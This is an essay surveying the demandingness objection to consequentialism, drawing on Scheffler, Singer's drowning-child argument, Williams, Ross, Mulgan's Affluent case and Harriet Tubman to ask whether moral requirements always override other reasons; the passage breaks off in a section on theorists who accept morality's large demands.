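# The Demandingness Objection to Consequentialism and Whether Moral Reasons Always Override Other Reasons

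## What consequentialism requires and what the dispute is about

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is. In the best-known version, an act is right only if no available alternative would have had a better outcome, with everyone's interests counting equally. Critics have long raised the demandingness objection, which is that this demands too much because there is nearly always something more useful to do with an evening or a month's pay. A related dispute is whether people must always do what morality requires, even if it requires large sacrifices, or whether other things in their lives can sometimes matter more.

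### The theory

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), splits consequentialism into two parts. The first is a ranking of states of affairs from best to worst. The ranking is impartial, so it is the same for everyone. If a world in which two strangers live and you die ranks above one in which you live and they die, it ranks higher for you as well as for them. The second part is a rule that tells each agent always to bring about the highest-ranked state of affairs they can. Scheffler admits that this is a simplification. Most consequentialists tell people to maximize expected value, weighting each possible outcome by its probability, because nobody knows exactly what will happen. The "outcome" also includes the act itself, so a consequentialist can count a killing as bad in itself when ranking outcomes.

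Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total satisfaction minus dissatisfaction, while others also count knowledge, beauty or friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classical utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of which a theorist could accept or reject separately. The heavy demands come mainly from the claims that agents must bring about the best outcome, that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, and that the agent's own perspective makes no difference to which outcome is better. Giving up the claim that pleasure is the only good does little to reduce these demands. A consequentialist who values knowledge above pleasure still has to ask whether the money for a new coat would do more good elsewhere.

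Some philosophers use "consequentialism" more broadly, for any theory on which only consequences matter. This includes egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Critics don't object that egoism demands too much sacrifice for strangers, so the broad usage doesn't help much in this dispute. Rule-consequentialists assess acts by the rules that would have the best results. Scheffler sets such variants aside and, like many who write about demandingness, uses "consequentialism" alone to mean the version that assesses each act directly.

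The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the rule for action. Watching television for an evening is wrong if you could do more good by volunteering at a food bank, and volunteering there is wrong if you could do still more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. *Consequentialism and its critics* states the doctrine as the claim that one ought always to do an act whose outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, so the agent may choose only between acts that tie for best.

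### Reasons, requirements and permissions

In this literature, a reason for action is a fact that counts for or against doing something. In Stephen Darwall's example from *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017), the likelihood of rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason to leave it at home. Both remain reasons even when one outweighs the other. Philosophers call reasons that can be outweighed in this way *pro tanto* reasons. An *all things considered* verdict comes only after weighing them, and small reasons can add up. Douglas Portmore, in *Morality and Practical Reasons*, imagines a teacher deciding whether to lose more than an hour of work by commuting to the office. One student who wants a meeting isn't enough to justify the trip, but five students are.

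If the reasons for an act are decisive, the agent ought, all things considered, to do it. Reasons that are merely sufficient justify the act, but another act may be justified too.

A moral requirement is an act that it would be morally wrong, all things considered, not to do. A person can have most reason to do something without being required to do it. In Portmore's example, he has most reason to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, since they would mean a lot to her and be little trouble for him, but he is obligated only to send a card. She has the right to demand the card and to blame him if he forgets it, but nobody has the right to demand the flowers. Darwall similarly holds that a wrong act is one that a person would be blameworthy for doing without an adequate excuse.

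A permissible act is one that isn't wrong. An act is *supererogatory* if it is morally better than some permissible alternative but isn't required. Sending only the card is permissible, so if sending the flowers is morally better, it is supererogatory.

Consequentialism leaves no room for acts of this last kind. Darwall illustrates the disagreement with a consequentialist and an opponent who thinks a person may do less than the best when the best act would demand a great sacrifice. The two can agree about which act has the strongest moral reasons behind it and still disagree about whether a person who does less has done wrong. A critic of consequentialism can therefore accept that giving away a fortune is the morally best thing to do with it, but reject the inference that it is required.

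Moral reasons are only one kind of reason. Comfort and convenience bear on whether to take an umbrella, but if the only umbrella in the hall belongs to someone else, taking it would be theft, and that seems to be a moral reason against taking it. Other people's needs are standard examples of moral reasons, and a person's comfort, career, art or loves are standard examples of non-moral ones, unless something else makes them moral matters. Darwall points out that adding up all the reasons of one kind gives a verdict of that kind, such as what someone prudentially or morally ought to do. Neither verdict settles what to do, because each leaves out reasons of other kinds.

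The boundary between moral and non-moral reasons is contested. The value of knowledge seems to give everyone a reason to promote inquiry, whatever they want, yet Darwall notes that it hardly seems wrong to neglect it. For consequentialists, a woman's own enjoyment counts in the impartial ranking exactly as much as a stranger's would, and to that extent it gives her a moral reason. But most people think she also has a reason of self-interest, because the enjoyment is hers. Much of the dispute is about what that additional reason can justify.

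### Singer's argument from the pond

The best-known case for a very demanding duty to help comes from Peter Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the aid from all sources stood at about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous donors, had given £14.75 million and had already put more than £275 million into the Concorde airliner. The argument runs roughly like this:

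1. It is bad when people suffer and die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we morally ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money to relief, and much of what they would otherwise buy has no comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give that money, and it is wrong of them not to.

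The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Singer supports with a case. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. The walker ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death.

Few people would disagree about the child. The principle becomes controversial when applied more widely, because it takes no account of distance or of how many others could help. Singer defends both features. A helper may know better what a neighbour needs, but relief workers on the spot can direct aid to a refugee almost as effectively, and distance in itself is no reason to discount anyone. Similarly, nobody would think the walker less obliged to save the child because other people stood around the pond doing nothing. Singer also considers the objection that nobody owes more than £5, since that amount from everyone in similar circumstances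 would be enough for all the refugees. He replies that £5 would be all each person owed if everyone else gave it, but they don't, so a larger gift prevents more suffering.

If Singer is right, giving to famine relief is not charity in the usual sense, which people may praise but nobody may demand. Someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when the old ones are warm enough, does wrong. The argument has a weakness for anyone who accepts Portmore's distinction between what we ought to do and what we are obligated to do. Singer says in a footnote that by "obligation" he means no more than "ought", and then concludes that not giving is wrong. A reader could grant that people ought to give, in the sense of having most reason to, and still want a further argument that they are to blame if they don't.

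Singer offers a strong and a moderate version of the second premise. The strong version is the one above. The moderate version requires people to prevent something *very* bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a case in which saving the child means breaking a promise to meet somebody. The strong principle still requires the rescue, because a broken appointment isn't comparable to a death, but if keeping a promise has any moral significance, the moderate principle no longer does.

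The two versions also differ in how much they require people to give. The strong version requires people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause as much suffering to themselves or their dependents as it would relieve. Singer accepts that this means living in very nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. It also means working full time to relieve suffering, while allowing for exhaustion, which makes people less effective. The moderate version might let people stop sooner, since reducing their families to that level could itself count as significantly bad. Singer thinks it would still require them to give enough that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. He believes the strong version, but offers the moderate one to show how much follows from a premise that hardly anyone would deny.

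Neither version is consequentialist. Both cover only preventing bad things, not promoting good ones, and the strong version makes an explicit exception for acts that are wrong in themselves. Singer leaves open that making others as happy as possible might be good without being required. In a world with a great deal of preventable misery, though, the strong version's requirements come close to those of consequentialism.

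The pond case alone can't establish a fully maximizing duty. Saving the child only muddies the rescuer's clothes, and agreeing that people should make such a small sacrifice gives us no reason to think they must make large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands observes that an argument for such a duty would have to begin with a case in which someone must give up both legs to save the child, or must die to save two children. Those verdicts are far from obvious, and people can reject them while consistently accepting the duty to save the child in the pond. The pond case may still show that substantial giving is a duty.

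Even that more modest use of it has critics. Some hold that emergencies create a special duty of rescue, stronger than any general duty to do good. Suppose you pass the pond on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If rescuing the child were just one more way of doing good, it would be wrong to stop. But many people think you must stop, and if they are right, the verdict about the pond doesn't fully apply to charitable giving.

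### Four questions about moral demands

Singer's argument concerns what people must do, and that is only one of the things at issue when someone protests that morality takes over too much of life. Scheffler (1992), in *Human Morality*, keeps apart four questions that are easy to run together:

- *Content*: what are people morally required to do, and how much can it cost them?
- *Scope*: which acts are open to moral assessment at all?
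- *Authority*: how much does a moral verdict weigh against everything else a person has reason to care about?
- *Deliberative role*: how far should moral considerations figure in people's thinking as they decide?

A family with £3,000 in savings could spend it on a fortnight by the sea or give it to famine relief, where it would do far more good. Singer's strong principle and more moderate views differ on the content of morality, meaning what it requires of the family. On Singer's principle, they must give the money. On a more moderate view, they may go on holiday, perhaps after giving something.

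Both sides assume that the holiday falls within the scope of morality, since even calling it permissible is a moral assessment. Someone else might say that how a family spends its summer isn't a moral matter at all. Pervasiveness, the claim that every voluntary act is open to moral assessment, rules out that view but is compatible with judging most holidays "perfectly all right".

Suppose the strict answer is correct and it would be wrong to go. The eldest child leaves home in the autumn, and this is the last summer the family will all have together. Those who think moral requirements always override other reasons will say that the parents have decisive reason to give the money away. Others will say that the parents have sufficient reason to go, so going would be morally wrong but not a mistake. Both positions are compatible with the strict view of what morality requires. A moderate view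 of what morality requires is also compatible with thinking that its requirements always override other reasons. A person might think the family is free to take the holiday, but also think that if the parents had promised the money to a sick relative, the holiday could not justify breaking that promise.

A further question is how much the parents should think about morality before they act. It would be strange if every act had to wait for a moral inquiry, even taking a sip of coffee, an example Joseph Raz mentions in *Human Morality*, his review of Scheffler's book of the same title. Scheffler's standard is much looser. It is usually enough that a person would not have acted as she did had she believed it wrong, and that she would have stopped to think had she noticed a moral objection. Parents who book the cottage simply because they long for the sea can meet that standard. Even a strict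 consequentialist might advise them to settle on a yearly sum for charity and then stop calculating. Meeting the standard does not settle whether the holiday is wrong, and they could be wrong to go even if they had never thought about famine.

According to Raz, Scheffler holds that every act is open to moral assessment, that moral thoughts need not fill our deliberations, and that moral demands are moderate. Scheffler leaves open the question of authority, which is whether moral requirements are always decisive. These positions are consistent, and it matters which question a person answers first. People sometimes doubt that moral requirements are decisive because they picture them as very strict. They reason that it would be mad for the parents to give their own children no special weight, so there must sometimes be good reason to defy morality. If moral requirements already make allowance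 for the children, the family was never required to give up the holiday, and the example does not show that they have reason to defy morality.

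## Why consequentialism leaves almost no act morally neutral

Most people think their days are full of morally neutral acts, which they may do or leave undone as they please. A consequentialist has to say that nearly every such act is either required or wrong. The reasoning is short:

1. Whenever you act, you could have done something else, even if that was only to sit still.
2. Each of these alternatives has an outcome.
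3. The outcomes form a single impartial ranking from best to worst.
4. An act is right only if no alternative has a better outcome.
5. So every act whose outcome falls short of the best is wrong, and if one act alone has the best outcome, you must do it.

You are free to choose only when two or more acts tie exactly for first place.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an act's consequences are the things that happen if you do it rather than the alternatives. Philosophers usually apply consequentialist theories only to what people do deliberately, which excludes hiccups and small twitches but little else.

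The alternatives also include options you didn't consider. Bernard Williams, a critic of consequentialism, allows in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart) that an act might not really be available to someone if his history, culture or psychology meant that it could never have occurred to him. But he thinks it unreasonable to say this of an act that merely didn't occur to him. The best alternative may therefore be one that you overlooked. If so, you did the wrong thing, even if you did as well as anyone with your knowledge could have done.

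### One evening, four options

Suppose you have a free evening and three ways to spend it, each with a score for how much good it would do. A point counts the same whoever benefits.

| Option | Good for you | Good for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch television | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ring a lonely friend | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Help at the food bank | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Suppose you can watch television, ring your friend or go to the food bank, and going to the food bank would do the most good. Consequentialism requires you to go to the food bank, so both other options are wrong. Ringing your friend is wrong even though it is kind, does more good than watching television and means giving up some of your own enjoyment. A consequentialist can add only that it would be less bad than watching television.

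Now the organiser tells you that the delivery driver is ill, and nobody else can take parcels to people who are unable to leave home. Driving the van would be tedious, worth 0 to you, but worth 16 to others. This makes it wrong to do the ordinary shift at the food bank, because you now have a better option. The shift would still do as much good as before, and you would still be giving up 4 points of your own enjoyment to do it.

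If the food bank has all the volunteers it needs and your friend is out, watching television may also have the best outcome of anything you could do. Consequentialism then requires you to watch it, and doing the ironing instead would be wrong. An evening's rest is therefore usually wrong, sometimes a duty, and hardly ever optional.

Consequentialism would leave you a choice only if a second option were also worth 16, such as a shift at a night shelter. You could then drive the van or go to the shelter, but staying at home would still be wrong. A tie between two options worth 7 wouldn't give you a choice, because both would be wrong.

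How often ties occur depends on which outcomes count. W. D. Ross points out in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that any act has countless effects on countless people. If actual outcomes are what matter, even which sock you put on first probably makes some difference in the long run, so exact ties will be very rare. Most consequentialists go by expected value instead, and you have no evidence that starting with the left sock is better than starting with the right. On their view the two acts tie for best, assuming that getting dressed is the best thing you could be doing. Most of the freedom that remains is the freedom to choose between different ways of doing the same thing.

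A consequentialist could leave people slightly more choice by giving up the complete ranking in the third step. Perhaps an evening of pleasure and an evening spent learning history are too different to compare, so that neither is better and they aren't equal. Then neither has a better alternative, and both may be permissible. Williams calls the insistence that situations must be comparable a peculiar feature of consequentialism. Someone who believes in keeping promises may have no general way of ranking states of affairs. But gaps in the ranking wouldn't do much to justify the evening at home, because it isn't hard to compare an hour of television with a week's food for someone who has none.

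### Answering for what we fail to prevent

For a consequentialist, only the state of the world has ultimate value, so an act matters only for what will happen if you do it and what will happen if you don't. Williams argues that this makes you just as responsible for what you allow or fail to prevent as for what you bring about yourself, if you are responsible for anything. He calls this *negative responsibility*. Suppose you watch television when you could be delivering food parcels in place of a driver who is ill. You may say that you are harming nobody, since you didn't make anyone hungry and the parcels are late because of the driver's illness. A consequentialist can't accept this defence, because you could have prevented the hunger.

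More exactly, suppose you know that the outcome will be O1 if you do X, and O2, which is worse, if you refrain. If you voluntarily refrain, you are responsible for O2. Here X is driving the van, and O2 is the evening on which you enjoy a film and several people go without food. Williams uses "responsible" to mean only that you have to take O2 into account when you decide what to do, just as you do your own actions. Whether anyone should blame you for O2 is a further question.

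Negative responsibility makes far more conduct open to moral criticism. Doing nothing becomes an option whose outcome you are responsible for, so it too is subject to moral judgment. You are also responsible for what other people will do if you don't stop them. Whether a bad outcome results from a flood or from somebody else's decision makes no difference in itself. In both of Williams's famous cases, George the chemist and Jim the traveller, another person will do harm if the agent declines to act.

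According to Williams, this extends a familiar principle of impartiality. Many people who aren't consequentialists agree that a benefit doesn't matter more just because it comes to me. They can still reject the further consequentialist claim that it doesn't matter whether I am the one who brings the benefit about.

Williams sets aside the question of how hard a utilitarian has to look for chances to do good, since the formula covers only outcomes you know about. But the theory already implies an answer. Searching is itself a way to spend time, so, like any other act, it is required as long as it does more good than the alternatives and wrong once it does less.

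Williams also shows how someone can resist this reasoning, with an example in which a man's keeping his promise will lead several other people to break theirs. We can agree that the world is better when more people keep their promises and still think that he should keep his own. The outcome in which the others keep theirs may be better, but it doesn't follow, as a consequentialist would always conclude, that it is his business to bring it about.

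### Moralities with gaps, and how Ross fills them

The most radical alternative is to deny any duty to promote the good. Some libertarians believe that morality consists only of constraints against killing, stealing, lying and the like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a view never requires you to help anyone, even when you could do so with no sacrifice. On the free evening, you may watch television, ring your friend, go to the food bank or drive the van, as long as you don't burgle your neighbour. You can obey all the constraints at once by sitting still, and usually in thousands of other ways. Most acts are therefore morally neutral on this view, but so is walking past the child in Singer's pond, which is why few people accept it.

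Ross's moral theory lies between this view and consequentialism, but it also leaves few acts neutral. He was arguing against the theory, which he attributes to G. E. Moore, that an act is right because it produces more good than any alternative. He thought this left out most of what connects us to other people. Besides being someone I could benefit, a person may be my creditor, my friend, my child or someone I have made a promise to. Each of these relations gives rise to what he calls a *prima facie duty*, a feature of an act that would make it my duty if nothing else about it were morally significant. His list includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring people. When these conflict, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of *prima facie* rightness over *prima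 facie* wrongness, which Ross says we have to judge case by case.

If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, a consequentialist has to break it. Ross, who is not a consequentialist, thinks we should keep the promise unless breaking it would do much more good.

But doing good is also on the list, and Ross sets no limit to it. He says that when we have no special obligation, such as a promise or a debt of gratitude, we ought to do what will produce the most good. On the free evening you have made no promises, so you must drive the van. If you had promised to ring your friend, you might have to ring, or feeding the hungry might outweigh the promise. Either way, it would be wrong to watch television. Ross's other duties can change which act is required, but they don't leave you free to do as you like.

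Ross thinks even your own pleasure gives rise to a duty, though he admits that we aren't normally aware of any duty to enjoy ourselves. He thinks this is because we already want pleasure so much that we seldom ask whether we ought to get it, and because most duties involve giving up some pleasure, so we come to think of duty and pleasure as opposed. But if pleasure is good, and we have a *prima facie* duty to produce as much good as we can, he sees no convincing way to leave out our own. So your 5 points from television count for Ross too, and when nothing more important is at stake, you have a duty to enjoy them.

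Any theory leaves almost no act morally neutral if it includes an open-ended duty to do as much good as possible and nothing in it permits you to do less, so this result is not unique to consequentialism. Singer's strong principle doesn't go quite as far because it covers only preventing bad things. Williams later argued that general obligations of this kind leave little room for morally indifferent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* gives Singer's move from saving one drowning child to saving every dying child as a classic example of how a particular obligation becomes a general one.

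### Assessing an act, requiring it and thinking about it

People who complain that morality gets into everything may have any of three claims in mind:

- We can assess every voluntary act morally.
- Every act is either required or wrong.
- We should think morally about every act before we do it.

The first claim, pervasiveness, is much weaker than the second, since a libertarian can assess each of your plans for the evening and find them all permissible. In *Is Every Action Morally Significant?*, Haldane (2011) explores the idea that every human action is morally significant, and he notes that nothing follows from it about how demanding morality is.

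The third claim is independent of the second. An anxious person with a very permissive moral code might still examine every act before doing it, in case it is one of the few the code forbids. And almost every act could be required or wrong even if people would do better not to think about this.

Consequentialists must accept the first claim and, except where options tie or cannot be ranked, the second. Most reject the third. They distinguish a *criterion of rightness* (what makes acts right) from a *decision procedure* (how to choose what to do). Someone who wants to fall asleep does better to count sheep than to keep checking whether she is asleep. Similarly, someone who wants to do the most good may do better by not calculating. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that critics who rejected the theory because it was hard to apply had confused the two.

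Consequentialists have good reasons not to calculate all the time, since calculating takes time and people who try to work out the best act often get it wrong. Some consequentialists therefore advise each person to find simpler rules that she will keep. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that the decision procedure consequentialists prescribe should consist mainly of rules. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, draws a similar distinction about motives. We can ask which motives have the best effects without assuming that the best one is an all-controlling desire to maximize utility.

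Suppose your rule is to help at the food bank on Thursdays and do as you like on other nights. This might be the best rule for you, because you would keep it for years, whereas you would give up a nightly rule after two weeks. On Tuesday you follow your rule and watch television. If an extra shift that night would have done more good, with no lasting harm to you or your habits, then it was wrong to stay in, even though the rule that allowed it was a good one to follow.

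Williams points out that anyone who adopts a rule of thumb knows in advance that some of the acts it recommends will be wrong, but can't identify them without the reflection that the rule is meant to avoid. He also imagines a society in which people produce the greatest happiness by acting with spontaneity and zest. Many of their acts would be wrong because something better was available, yet replacing those acts would destroy the zest.

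But Williams doubts that someone who judges each act directly by its consequences can separate the criterion from the decision procedure. This person's view is distinctive for its account of which acts are right, and for a utilitarian, the only point of asking which acts are right is to decide what to do. The view must therefore concern what people should ask themselves when they decide, so the third claim still applies.

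This argument is too quick. Someone could use the criterion in January to choose a rule for the year, and in December to judge whether the rule had been too lax, without consulting it day to day. Williams replies in effect that the less people deliberate, the fewer right acts they will do, unless deliberation is itself harmful. He thinks this utilitarian can hardly believe that it is, but it isn't clear why not. A father who weighed the general good before every bedtime story might well be a worse father, and a utilitarian can notice this as easily as anyone else.

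### One thought too many

Williams's best-known argument on this subject comes from a later essay and concerns a case from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. As Callcut explains, Fried suggested that when impartial considerations favour neither person, the man may save his wife because she is his wife. This is no more unfair than a lottery, since the stranger's husband could just as easily have been the one in a position to help.

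Williams objected to the idea that a man needs a moral principle to justify saving his wife rather than a stranger. If the man is moved both by the thought that this is his wife and by the thought that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many"; his wife might have hoped the first would be enough.

The rescue example can be read as an argument against pervasiveness. If we can assess every act morally, we can assess this rescue, and we will presumably find it permissible. If it is permissible, the man should be moved at least partly by the thought that it is. But a good husband wouldn't be, so some acts must lie outside the scope of morality.

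Scheffler rejects the second step. Judging an act permissible doesn't imply that the person doing it should be moved by its permissibility. We can say that the man did nothing wrong without wanting him to have told himself so as he dived in. His moral beliefs may still matter in the background, as Scheffler describes, if he would have held back had he thought the rescue wrong. We would want him to hold back, for example, if he could have reached her only by pushing a child out of a lifeboat.

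This seems right about the husband, and it answers the argument against pervasiveness. But Raz is not sure it removes the worry about an over-moralized life. He asks whether what Scheffler says about permissible acts is also true of duties. Suppose parents have a duty to develop their children's appreciation of music. Some do this out of sheer delight in the music and never wonder whether it is their duty. It would be odd to find a moral defect in them, but someone who thinks we should do our duty from a sense of duty might have to.

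The question matters more for a consequentialist than for Scheffler, because under consequentialism almost every permissible act is also required. If it is right to save the wife, it is almost always a duty to save her, so a defence that covered only merely permissible acts would hardly ever apply. Ross's view of duty offers a way to extend the defence to required acts. He holds that we have duties to do certain acts, but no duty to do them from particular motives. On this view, the parents and the husband have done everything that duty requires.

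The other half of Scheffler's standard, that a person should stop and think when she notices a moral objection, raises a harder problem. If morality is moderate, this will happen only now and then. But a convinced consequentialist knows that she could nearly always be doing something better. Every charity appeal, and every glance at the clock during a film, may remind her of a reason to think she is acting wrongly. Moral thoughts would constantly interrupt her, even though she isn't required to begin with them.

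She could train herself to ignore these reminders, and a two-level consequentialist would probably advise it. Williams objects that people can't be genuinely spontaneous while also reassuring themselves that their spontaneity is for the best. He may overstate the difficulty, since plenty of people decide to take a holiday for their health and then forget about their health once they are there. But even if she never again feels guilty about an evening at home, staying in will usually still be wrong by consequentialist standards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who object that consequentialism is too demanding believe that they really are free to stay in, not just permitted to think as if they were.

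## The demandingness objection and the costs it counts

The belief that people really are free to stay in becomes an argument against consequentialism once we add a claim about what a moral theory may ask. Seven Pillars Institute's *Demandingness Objection* gives the argument in a form it takes from the philosopher Tim Mulgan:

1. There is some demand, D, that consequentialism makes of people.
2. It is unreasonable for any moral theory to ask this of them.
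3. So some of consequentialism's demands are unreasonable.

To reject the theory on this basis, we also need the claim that no acceptable moral theory makes unreasonable demands. Bruder and Tanyi (2014) spell this out in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?* and word the second premise as a claim about intuition, namely that D *strikes people* as unreasonable.

Tanyi points out in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* that "unreasonable" could mean two things here. It could mean that people aren't morally required to make the sacrifice, so consequentialism is mistaken about what morality requires. Or it could mean that people don't have decisive reason to make it, even if morality requires it. On the first reading, the family with £3,000 may take their holiday without doing wrong. On the second, they have sufficient reason to go even if it is wrong, which counts against consequentialism only if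 consequentialists also claim that their requirements are decisive. Most of the debate has used the first reading.

### Affluent and Harriet Tubman

Mulgan (1994) gives a standard example in *The Demands of Consequentialism*. Affluent, a woman in a rich country who already gives significant sums to charity, can afford a donation to a reputable aid agency or music lessons for her children, but not both. She buys the lessons because she loves her children, although she knows the money would have done far more good at the agency. In Mulgan's 2001 book of the same title, she buys theatre tickets for herself instead. Both purchases are wrong under consequentialism for the same reason, though many people would find the lessons easier to defend.

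Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* starts with Harriet Tubman, whom nobody could call selfish. She escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back 13 to 19 times, rescuing 70 to 300 people. A childhood head injury had left her with seizures and narcolepsy. She travelled in winter, when fewer people were outside to see her, and the Fugitive Slave Laws later forced her to take people all the way to Canada. On one journey she saw the man who had enslaved her, and got away by pretending to chase some chickens. She later worked as a spy and a nurse for the Union army, and died nearly penniless in a home for the poor that she had founded.

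Yet Tubman could probably have made one more journey. She might have rescued a few more people by going to places that were easier to reach than the area where her family lived. If so, consequentialism implies that she sometimes acted wrongly. A consequentialist can add that she did far better than almost anyone else, but it still seems outrageous to say that she gave too much weight to her own comfort. People who press the objection conclude that a standard Tubman fails to meet isn't suitable for human beings.

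Nearly everyone will agree about Tubman, but her case rules out only theories that require almost everything of us. Most of us would still fall short of a theory that required a tenth of what she did. Sobel notes that defenders of the objection want to protect ordinary lives too, and for that they need the verdict on Affluent. That verdict is less secure, because it doesn't seem outrageous to tell a well-off woman that she should have sent the second cheque.

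### What makes a demand large

The obvious way to measure a moral demand is by how much complying with it would reduce your well-being, but people who object to demandingness may have other burdens in mind.

You can lose your projects without losing much happiness. A composer who gave up music to do more good as an actuary might be just as contented after a year or two, but she would still have lost what she had organised her life around.

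You can also lose your freedom to choose. Scheffler calls a morality *confining* to the extent that it narrows the range of acceptable things you can do. Imagine a doctor who most wants to work in a refugee camp and would also do the most good there. Under consequentialism, she gives up nothing she wants, but it would be wrong for her to do anything else. Tanyi reports that Liam Murphy doubts whether confinement is a separate cost, since much of what is bad about it is that it makes people's lives go worse. The doctor's case is a good test of this because, if there is something objectionable about her position, lost well-being can't explain it.

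Finally, a morality's demands may never stop. Sobel imagines the complaint that morality never gives you even a weekend off. Two years of hard national service might be a greater burden in total than a lifetime of being on call, but the service would end.

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the *breadth* of a theory's demands from their *depth*. Demands are broad if they reach into every part of life, and deep if they require large sacrifices of welfare. A rule against doing the ironing when watching television would be slightly better is broad but shallow. A duty to give up a kidney is deep but takes up only a few weeks of your life. Consequentialism is demanding in both ways. Confinement and the lack of let-up are mostly matters of breadth.

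Other theories can also be very demanding. Cullity points out that you might give your own interests much more weight than a stranger's and still accept that you must save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. There is nearly always another life to save, so the small sacrifices add up. He finds the same pattern in respect for other people's freedom. Your car's fumes may keep someone who is very sensitive to them indoors, and giving up the car might restrict you only slightly. But if you accepted every slight restriction that would greatly increase someone else's freedom, you would have little freedom left.

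These are all costs to the person who has to act. Someone who dies for lack of a kidney also bears a cost, and Sobel argues that defenders of the objection must explain why that cost should count for less.

### Asking too much and permitting too much

Critics also say that consequentialism permits too much. Suppose a surgeon could save two patients by secretly killing a third and using his organs, with no other bad effects. Consequentialism permits and even requires this. Most people are horrified on behalf of the man who dies, not the surgeon. They think the theory lacks a constraint against killing, whereas Affluent's defenders want an *agent-centred permission*, which would allow her to do less than the best because of the sacrifice that doing the best would require of her.

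A theory can have either of these without the other. It could forbid the surgeon to kill and still require you to give away nearly everything you own. Singer's strong principle does both, because it makes an exception for acts that are wrong in themselves. A theory could also permit the killing but never require you to give anything away. Adding constraints can even increase the sacrifice a theory requires. If a man can survive only by killing somebody, a constraint against killing requires him to die.

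This makes it harder to say why people direct the demandingness objection at consequentialism in particular. Tanyi mentions that Kantian ethics can forbid a lie that would save lives, and that living up to the standard of a perfectly virtuous person would be exhausting. He offers two provisional explanations. One is that consequentialism leaves no room for supererogatory acts. The other, which he takes from Portmore, is that it requires enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. You would have to give up your life, or the lives of the people you love most, even if the benefit to others exceeded the loss by only one unit. The second explanation is more persuasive, because requiring such sacrifices for so little seems wrong even to people who think morality sometimes requires heroism.

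### Replies that the demands are smaller than they look

Consequentialists who reject the first premise say their theory requires less than critics think. Suppose Affluent has $1,000 and the music lessons would cost all of it.

One reply is that Affluent knows her own children best. She can choose a teacher who suits them, and she will notice if the lessons go badly, but she knows almost nothing about the people the agency helps. Mulgan says that Mill and Sidgwick discussed this argument and that Frank Jackson has defended it more recently. But Affluent doesn't need to know the people she helps if the agency's staff do. Even if overheads and mistakes used up half her money, the other $500 would probably do more good as medicine for families who can't afford any. Mulgan thinks it fairly obvious that the best agencies can do more with our money than we can by spending it within our own privileged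 circles. The reply works better for things other than money, such as sitting up with her daughter when she has a fever, which nobody at the agency can do.

Another reply is that people who give up their friends and pleasures to help others tend to burn out. Sobel credits Peter Railton with defending this reply forcefully. Suppose that Affluent could give $11,000 a year, but would stop after five years, when she had given $55,000. If she instead spent $1,000 of it each year on a holiday with friends, she would give the remaining $10,000 a year for thirty years, or $300,000 in total. Consequentialism then requires her to take the holiday. But this reply justifies only spending that leads to more good in the long run. If Affluent would give just as much without the music lessons, it doesn't justify them.

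Consequentialists also point out that their theory would require much less in a better world. If nobody were desperately poor, music lessons might be the best use of the $1,000. If every rich person gave, perhaps $200 from each would be enough. So we should blame the state of the world, or the people who give nothing, for how much Affluent must give. This may be fair, but the other $800 would still do more good at the agency, so she must send that too, just as Singer's donors must give more than £5. To let her stop at $200, we would have to change the theory, as Murphy proposes.

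### Wrong but blameless

A consequentialist could concede that Affluent acts wrongly and still deny that she is to blame. Mulgan takes this suggestion from Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She acts wrongly, but out of a love for her child that belongs to one of the best sets of motives anyone could have. She could have acted differently only if her motives had been worse, and changing them would have made things worse overall.

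Mulgan doubts that this excuses Affluent. If she were more impartial, she would regularly give large sums to charity. Her children would lose something, but strangers would gain far more, so her actual motives are not the best. In another of Parfit's cases, Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die. Things would have gone better if she had been more impartial, but she could not have known that she would ever face such a choice. Affluent can't say the same, because she has known for some time that she would face choices like this one.

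Some consequentialists judge acts of praise and blame by their effects, as Sidgwick did with praise. They can say that we should praise Tubman warmly because criticising her would discourage everyone else. Mulgan replies that blaming an innocent person as an example to others might also be useful, but it wouldn't make that person blameworthy. The consequentialists' answer also doesn't help Affluent decide what to do with her money, because she wants to know whether buying the lessons would be wrong, and they must still say that it would.

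Sachs (2019), in *Demanding the demanding*, reviews the evidence and finds no good reason to be confident that asking a great deal of people discourages them. He tentatively suggests that people who accept a demanding theory will come close to living by it.

### Accepting the demands and distrusting the intuition

Singer and Shelly Kagan agree that morality requires very large sacrifices and reject the second premise instead. They have to explain why so many people think otherwise. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case quotes Murphy's remark that demands on this scale "strike just about everyone as absurd".

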